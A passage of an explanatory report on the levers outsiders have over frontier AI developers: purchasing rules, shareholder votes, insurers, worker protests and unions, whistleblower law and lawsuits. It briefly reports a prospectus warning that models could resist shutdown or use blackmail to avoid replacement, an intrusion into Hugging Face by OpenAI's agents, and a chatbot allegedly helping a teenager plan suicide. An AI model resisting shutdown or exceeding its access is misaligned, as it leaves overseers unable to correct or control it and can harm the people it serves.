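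The dispute could also affect future safeguards. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. They were arguing for one side, and nobody has shown that a developer dropped a safeguard for this reason. But developers do have an incentive not to promise restrictions on military use, because without such a promise they can't get into a dispute about keeping it.

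### Government purchasing rules

Governments can also set conditions for all their suppliers at once. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-22, on how US agencies should buy AI. It requires contracts to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, and it requires agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier. Business customers negotiate essentially the same protections for themselves.

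A second set of rules concerns what models say. Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under budget office guidance from that December, suppliers must provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, as well as a way for users to report problems. If a supplier doesn't comply, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

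Documentation is probably the easiest requirement for large developers to meet, since they already publish most of it. The demand that models be "ideologically neutral" is much vaguer, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. An official could use the rule against a model that is biased or against one whose answers the administration dislikes. Even a good rule may not help the public, because a developer can build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave its other models unchanged.

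Hegseth's instruction of January 2026 was a purchasing rule too, and it required suppliers to remove limits. A government that wanted stronger safeguards could use a purchasing rule to require, for example, an independent test of any model before buying it. Purchasing rules are usually quicker to introduce than legislation, but the next administration can reverse them just as easily.

### Shareholder votes

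Shareholders in US companies can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. Most resolutions are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that passes. In most proposals about AI, shareholders have requested a report. At Microsoft, about 36% of votes in December 2024 supported a report on the risks of how the company obtains AI training data. Earlier that year, proposals for reports on AI and misinformation received about 18% of votes at Alphabet and 17% at Meta.

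Part of the difference comes from who holds the votes. Microsoft's shares carry one vote each, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta own shares that carry ten. The official result can therefore understate a proposal's support among other shareholders. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founders own ten of them with ten votes each. The founders have 100 votes and everyone else has 90. If two-thirds of the other votes support a proposal and the founders oppose it, it gets 60 of the 190 votes, or 32%.

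Something similar happened at Meta, where 17% of the votes were in favour of the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, so that 17% was more than two-fifths of the rest. That is a substantial protest, but he could have defeated the proposal even if every other shareholder had voted for it.

Getting a shareholder proposal onto the ballot has also become harder. Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to confirm that they could leave a proposal out. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop reviewing most of these requests for the coming season of annual meetings, which left companies freer to decide whether to exclude proposals.

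### What Anthropic's filing tells investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Almost a third of its 335 pages describe risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. If Anthropic used its models to build their successors, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect. New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to test properly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the list covers the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation.

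Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second prospectus because Anthropic's contains little about the risks to everyone else. The blogger thezvi thought the filing played down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also noted that Anthropic didn't offer to slow down on its own. On the day trading began, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, and said that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise would be more reassuring if someone outside the company could enforce it.

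New shareholders in Anthropic can't outvote either the founders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). If the company that holds the founders' special share includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment. That would strengthen the trust, which elects four of the seven directors, but it wouldn't give public shareholders control of the board.

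A listing does give outsiders more information. Anthropic must now publish regular financial reports and promptly disclose certain major events. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This gives Anthropic a reason to describe its safety work accurately. But such a suit would compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price, not people harmed by a model. Describing a risk in detail also protects the company, because investors can't then easily claim that it hid the risk.

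Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, some of its shareholders can also sue to enforce its directors' duty to its public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders in a listed benefit corporation need at least $2 million in shares to do so. Before Anthropic was listed, they would have needed 2% of the company, a much higher barrier. Judges give directors a lot of freedom in carrying out this duty, however, and the law doesn't let members of the public sue just because they stand to benefit from the company's purpose.

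Investors can also sell their shares, which could make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money. There was little sign of that in November. After reading that the product might threaten humanity, investors paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's proposed range of $70 to $78. The price rose by more than a third on the first day.

### Insurers

Insurers have a reason to care about safety that most shareholders lack, because they pay when something goes wrong but earn nothing extra when the company they insure grows. In the 19th century, American insurers inspected steam boilers and declined to cover dangerous ones. In principle, they could take a similar approach to AI by charging less to insure a well-tested model or refusing to cover a reckless developer.

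So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage, defamation and similar claims connected with generative AI. A narrower version excludes only defamation and related claims. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

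These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in one copyright settlement. In its filing, Anthropic warned that damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure.

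Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They set premiums from records of past losses, and frontier AI has a short record. They also rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time, but a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once.

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer delaying or changing a model because an insurer raised its premium or refused to cover it. Developers can legally operate without this insurance, and Anthropic has enough cash to pay a $300 million claim more than 400 times. An insurer's refusal would matter more if the law required developers to have cover, as it does for nuclear power plants in the United States. Some start-ups, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, make insurance conditional on an audit, but they mainly serve companies that sell AI agents built on other developers' models.

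For now, insurers are more likely to influence developers through the developers' customers than directly. A hospital whose insurance no longer covers mistakes by AI has to bear the risk itself, stop using the model, or ask the developer for a broader indemnity. If enough large customers asked, the developer would have to pay for more of the harm its models cause, which would give it a stronger financial reason to prevent that harm.

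## What leverage do workers have?

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced out most of the company's board within five days. They could do this because OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. Few workers who object to a developer's decision have this much leverage, and OpenAI's staff used theirs to bring back a chief executive rather than to make the company more cautious.

### Where the leverage comes from

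Belfield argues that AI workers have strong bargaining power because they are hard to replace and AI products need constant maintenance. A developer can't prepare for a strike by building up stock, as a car maker can, or keep going with a skeleton crew. Some workers are also willing to leave on principle. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

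Pay for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). These researchers can easily move to a rival, and when they do, their employer loses their work and a competitor gains it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that within one month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

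Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model performs in tests or what a military contract requires. They can use this knowledge in arguments with managers, or take it to a regulator or a journalist.

### What holds workers back

Developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest over time, so employees receive them only if they stay. Suppose an engineer joins with $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns in protest after one year, she gives up $3 million. After a stock-market listing, staff can eventually sell their vested shares and may then be able to afford to leave. But employees who still own shares lose money if their protest damages the company.

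Confidentiality agreements limit what workers can say, often even after they leave. Informal pressure does too. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi says that interviews about the dangers of AI tend to feature former employees because developers discourage current ones from speaking, mainly through company culture but sometimes by refusing permission.

AI may also make the workers less necessary. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. Someone still has to decide what to build and check the results, so the figure doesn't mean the company could dismiss 80% of its engineers. The remaining experts might become more valuable for a time, but some researchers told Axios that they expected their bargaining power to shrink as AI took over more of their work. Union supporters at Google DeepMind give the same reason for organising now.

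Belief in the employer's mission can also limit workers' leverage. Someone who thinks her company is the most responsible developer may be reluctant to threaten it, because a rival would benefit. But the same belief can lead workers to protest when the company seems to abandon its principles. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind developer said colleagues who had joined to benefit humanity felt "quite betrayed" by the company's military work.

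### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's staff won their best-known victory in 2018. In March, news reports revealed that the company was working on drone footage for the Pentagon under a program called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

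The evidence that the staff caused this is strong. Google had been expanding its military business, and leaked emails suggested that it expected much more revenue from Maven than the $9 million managers had mentioned to staff. But it changed course within three months of the protest. The concession also cost Google fairly little, because it only had to let a small contract run out, while a wave of resignations could have damaged far more valuable projects. The protest didn't end the programme, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors.

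The pledge had some effect on later decisions. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and said the work might conflict with its principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

But staff had no power to enforce the pledge, and Google removed it in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive defended the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. By spring 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

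### Why Project Nimbus was different

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Employees of both companies began protesting soon after it was signed in 2021. In April 2024 some occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people involved in the protests and kept the contract.

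Israeli officials had anticipated such a campaign. They said in 2021 that the contract prevented the companies from shutting down services because of a boycott or refusing to serve particular government bodies. The Nimbus protesters were therefore asking Google to break a contract, not just to let one expire as the Maven protesters had. If Google had broken it, the company would have faced a legal dispute and lost a large customer, and other governments might have doubted whether they could rely on it. Google had also laid off thousands of people in 2023, which probably made staff more cautious about joining a protest.

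A buyer can therefore use the contract to protect itself against a supplier's employees. Workers have a better chance of influencing a deal if they learn of it before their employer signs it.

### The revolt at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return late on Tuesday, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

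This threat met both conditions for credibility. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so employees could leave without losing their income or colleagues. They also promised to stay if the board agreed to their demands. Free-riding was less of a problem than in most collective threats because nearly everyone had signed and Microsoft could take them all. Refusing would not have let the directors restrain the technology, since the same people would probably have continued the work at Microsoft, beyond the control of OpenAI's non-profit board.

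Many employees admired Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Accounts differ on how much the dismissal had to do with safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. But Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Whatever the directors' reasons, their job was to supervise the chief executive, and the staff's threat stopped them from removing him permanently.

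### Military work in 2026

Staff had much less success opposing the Pentagon's demand that developers allow "all lawful uses" of their AI. In February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the demand, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They urged their companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract anyway, though it amended the wording on surveillance days later.

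Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed another letter, this one opposing their own company's Pentagon deal. Google went ahead with the deal. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes terms that rule out domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but give Google no right to veto the government's decisions about how to use the company's technology.

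Google had more to lose by refusing than in 2018. Several competitors had accepted similar terms and could have taken the work, and the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from its other customers for refusing. The six hundred people who signed the letter were also a small part of Google's workforce, and signing didn't commit them to resign.

### Unionising at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London responded by seeking union recognition. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to ask for it, which would require Google to negotiate with the CWU and another union, Unite. They want to end the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Only people who had already joined the union voted, so the result doesn't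 show how much support the campaign has among DeepMind's staff overall.

In May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The talks failed to satisfy the unions, and on 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a binding ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A CWU official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that about 1,200 employees would vote soon.

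Even if the union wins the ballot, it might not get to negotiate over military contracts. Management argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, and UK law largely supports this. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to discuss more. The right to refuse certain projects is probably the most achievable of the ethical demands, because it concerns employees' own duties. For the same reason, it would be a safer basis for a legal strike than a demand that Google drop a customer.

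The union could still have influence without a legal right to negotiate over contracts. One employee told The National that staff might hold a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini, Google's main AI model. Staff have not tried this on a large scale, so nobody knows how many would take part or how soon Google would notice.

Google has made a smaller concession to a different union, Prospect, which can now speak to Google's British employees about joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The deal covers about 7,000 employees but not those at DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it had signed to comply with new employment law, and the deal doesn't require Google to negotiate over anything.

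### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint statement by frontier developers' staff, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026 and addressed to the US government. It warned that automating AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of such research at the frontier. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the signatories said competition discouraged any company or country from doing so alone.

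The open letter had 1,134 signatories at launch. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but 267 people withheld their names. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes estimates, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the launch.

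Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is therefore weak evidence that workers can change their employers' minds. thezvi argues that its cautious wording attracted people who disagreed about whether to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought it understated the danger.

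By the autumn, the government had not clearly granted the petition's request to build international tools to control the pace of research. Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement in September that included independent auditors, but auditing individual companies is different from building those tools. Some developers paused training during 2026, but OpenAI's July pause began before the petition appeared, and Altman attributed it to a security breach.

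Staff had a clearer effect on OpenAI's politics. Besides donating to Trump's super PAC, Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes restrictive AI regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed the company to clarify its links to the group. On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group, though Transformer says the statement left out an OpenAI executive's role in setting it up.

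In September, the Brockmans abandoned plans to give the super PAC another $25 million. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes an internal message in which Brockman said the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". This is unusually direct evidence that staff discontent mattered, although politicians had also been attacking the donations. The super PAC was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

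### The cost of speaking out

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and departing employees who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, refused and said he had expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. Within a week, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and had released most of them from the promise. There is little doubt that publicity caused the reversal, because the original intention was in writing and the company abandoned it within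 days of the exposure. The threat was easier to give up because, according to OpenAI, it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers to end agreements that bar criticism over "risk-related concerns", let staff report them anonymously, support open criticism, and not retaliate. TIME quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

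Google DeepMind still had a lifelong non-disparagement clause in 2026, according to Steinhorn. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over the company's military contracts, made the clause public, and DeepMind is now considering removing it from existing contracts. But her resignation also left the union campaign with one fewer supporter inside the company.

Other resignations have had a more visible effect on politicians than on employers. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly, and Robert O'Callahan left a Google team designing faster AI chips. Both had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. thezvi describes lawmakers hurrying to arrange briefings after Coxon's announcement, but there is no sign that either company changed its plans.

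### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly addresses the complaint in the 2024 letter by protecting some warnings about dangers that aren't illegal. The table compares it with the EU's rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025.

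| | California | European Union | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
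| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues who can act on the report | The employer or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances | Federal agencies, Congress or managers |
| What happens after retaliation | They can sue, and may recover legal fees | The employer must prove that it had another reason | They can complain to the Labor Department, then sue |

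Suppose an OpenAI employee in San Francisco discovers that the company has skipped a test for dangerous biological capabilities that its published safety framework requires. Under California's act, she would go through these steps:

1. She checks whether she is covered. A member of the safety testing team probably is, but an engineer who makes the chatbot run faster probably isn't.
2. She checks whether her information qualifies. The act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the skipped test is probably a breach. If no rule required the test, she would need reasonable cause to believe that there was a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
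3. She chooses whom to tell. She can go to the attorney general or use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, which should give her monthly updates. The act doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper.
4. If OpenAI punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

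The engineer who isn't covered still has some protection, because an older California law applies to any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government. She has much less protection if she wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

The EU protects more kinds of worker and sometimes allows them to go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or a danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the rules may be little help to someone fired in San Francisco. The proposed federal act would protect American workers in any job at a developer, including those who report a serious danger that isn't illegal.

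### Workers outside the companies

AI can also affect writers, actors and the people who label training data, but most of them don't work for a frontier developer and can't threaten to leave one. Film and television writers used their leverage over studios that wanted to use AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as an author or require writers to use it, and must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. The contract doesn't bind AI developers, and the two sides left open whether anyone may train AI on the writers' scripts.

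Data labellers do work developers need, but many are employed by contractors in countries with low wages. If they strike, the developer can often move the work to another contractor.

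## What can lawsuits force developers to do?

Film and television writers could strike against the studios that employed them, but not against AI developers. Authors, who don't work for AI developers either, have sued them instead. Their case against Anthropic over pirated books led to a $1.5 billion settlement, far more than the QuitGPT boycott is likely to have cost OpenAI.

Lawsuits have been less effective at controlling what developers do next. In autumn 2026, Florida, eight other states and four non-profits asked courts to restrict the development of new models. By early December, there were no reports that any had succeeded.

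### The stages of a lawsuit

A US lawsuit against a developer can fail at any of five stages:

1. The plaintiff needs standing, which means a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. Federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc v OpenAI Inc* (2024) describes a case that failed here. A news publisher complained that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on its articles after removing details such as the authors' names. The judge found that the removal had done the publisher no actual harm and that ChatGPT was not likely enough to reproduce the articles.
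2. The conduct must break a law. Judges often decide this before either side has presented evidence, by asking whether the plaintiff would have a claim if the allegations were true.
3. Both sides must disclose relevant documents, including embarrassing ones.
4. The plaintiff must prove the allegations, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.
5. The court must choose a remedy. It can award damages, which are money for harm already done, or issue an injunction.

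Most lawsuits that survive the early stages end in a settlement, with terms the parties negotiate themselves. A settlement can include promises that a judge might not have ordered, but it usually leaves the legal question undecided.

A case can take years to reach trial, so plaintiffs who fear immediate harm may ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. They usually have to show that they will probably win and that money could not repair the harm they would suffer in the meantime. The judge also weighs how the order would affect the defendant and the public.

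A lawsuit can change a company's conduct long before a court decides it. Managers may want to avoid legal fees or the disclosure of documents, and they know that a jury will be less forgiving if the same harm happens again after a warning. Federal evidence rules also stop plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the original product was defective, so a company can fix its product without the fix counting as an admission. California's rules offer less protection in some product cases.

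### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could lawfully scan printed books it had bought. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirate websites. The following month he allowed the three to sue on behalf of other authors whose books were in that library.

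This greatly increased the amount Anthropic could have to pay, because US copyright law allows damages for each work infringed. Owners of registered works can claim statutory damages without proving that they lost money. These damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Three authors with one book each could have won at most $450,000. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), the settlement would have Anthropic pay about $3,000 per work, which implies that it covers about 500,000 works.

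| Damages per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (usual legal minimum) | $375 million |
| $3,000 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $75 billion |

To use invented probabilities, suppose Anthropic saw an 80% chance that a jury would award the minimum and a 20% chance that it would award $15,000 per work, a tenth of the maximum. The expected cost of a trial would be 0.8 × $375 million + 0.2 × $7.5 billion = $1.8 billion, so settling for $1.5 billion would be cheaper. A cautious company could reasonably have paid more than the expected cost to avoid a verdict that might bankrupt it. Anthropic also had little time, because the court had scheduled the trial for 1 December 2025 (Justia, *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*, 2024). Investors would have hesitated to fund a company facing a possible $75 billion award.

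Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Besides paying, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw or retrain any model, and it can still train models on books it obtains lawfully.

The lawsuit also had less effect on how Anthropic gets its books than one might expect from the size of the settlement. The company had begun buying and scanning printed books in early 2024, months before the authors sued. The settlement may have discouraged other developers from using pirate libraries, but it gave them no reason to stop training on books.

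The settlement did not end the litigation. Levy's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* reports that writers who brought a separate case in December 2025 objected to settling such claims at "bargain-basement rates". The music publisher BMG (2026) accused Anthropic of downloading pirated works and sharing copies with other people. In June 2026 more than 100 authors sued over nearly 500 works, according to EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026). They could win up to $75 million at the statutory maximum but would get about $1.5 million at the settlement rate, so authors with strong claims have a reason to sue separately.

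### Lawsuits over harm to young users

Families have sued over suicides and other injuries that they blame on chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. They sued for damages and an injunction. The changes they want include age verification, parental controls and software that automatically ends conversations about methods of suicide, according to Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*.

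OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products soon after families sued, but other people were pressing them at the same time.

| Period | Lawsuit | Product change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sues Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death | Character.AI announces new protections for minors within a day | Extensive press coverage |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | The Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
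| August–September 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI on 26 August | OpenAI announces parental controls on 2 September and releases them on the 29th | Letter from 44 attorneys general, federal inquiry, Senate hearing |
| September–November 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | On 29 October, it announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | The same federal inquiry, a new California law and a federal bill |

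The first row is the best evidence that a lawsuit prompted an announcement. But a company can't design and build new protections in a day, so Character.AI must have been working on them already, perhaps because it knew that a lawsuit was coming.

OpenAI's parental controls match one of the Raines' demands, and the company promised the controls within a week of the lawsuit. But it didn't meet every demand. For example, it chose to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of verifying everyone's age. OpenAI was already responding to concerns about how people used ChatGPT before the lawsuit, since it had started reminding users to take breaks three weeks earlier.

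Character.AI attributed its October 2025 decision to news reports and questions from regulators. A company defending itself in court has little reason to credit the lawsuits against it, but the dates fit its explanation. The day before the decision, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

The lawsuits helped create the other pressures, so trying to separate the two may be a mistake. The suits gave journalists detailed allegations and extracts from conversations, and Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing. If the families had not sued, regulators and legislators would probably have known less and acted later.

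The companies' main legal arguments remain largely untested. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the mother's case against Character.AI. The judge said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the deaths. OpenAI still faced dozens of private lawsuits in October 2026, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

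### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it when it was only a non-profit. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its leaders had broken their promise to develop AI for the public benefit and had used a charity to build a profitable business.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring before trial. She considered it a "toss-up" whether Elon Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would have legally bound OpenAI to use the money for its stated purpose. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, and Musk lost the case in the spring of 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) counted the defeat of Musk's company xAI on 15 June as his second courtroom loss to OpenAI in less than a month.

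Musk's defeat suggests that a charity's stated purpose gives outsiders little protection, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI has kept to its purpose. Few outsiders could bring such a case, because enforcing a charity's purpose is mainly a job for state attorneys general. Musk had an unusually good claim to be heard and could afford years of litigation. He also owned a competitor, which gave him a commercial reason to obstruct OpenAI. Even if he had won, the judge would have had to decide whether to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on for months.

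### Florida's request to restrict training

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors examined the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, accuses the company of deceiving consumers, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance, among other things. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting and calls ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

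On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and from describing it as safe or reliable.

Much of Uthmeier's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a warning from OpenAI board member Paul Christiano about "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, and a speech by Altman to the UN Security Council. Altman had said that developers shouldn't train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could control it. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Uthmeier wrote in the motion that OpenAI's leaders had asked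 the government "to tie them to the mast".

These statements make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the danger as imaginary. But a general forecast doesn't prove that a particular product breaks consumer law. Altman can also want rules for all developers and oppose an order against OpenAI alone without contradicting himself. If courts give such warnings much weight, executives may stop making them in public.

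Uthmeier has some legal advantages over a private plaintiff. Florida's consumer law authorises him to sue for the state, so he doesn't have to show that he was harmed himself. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he also argues that the state can get an injunction by showing that it will probably win, without having to show irreparable harm. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court in September.

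The request to restrict training is still ambitious. According to Tom's Hardware, an injunction under Florida's consumer law takes effect "throughout the state", so it probably wouldn't apply to training elsewhere. A judge could more easily order OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to children in Florida.

Three days before Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models, so the motion can't have caused the pause. OpenAI can resume training when it decides that its safeguards are good enough, whereas under an injunction somebody else would also have to agree. The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

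### The eight states' lawsuits

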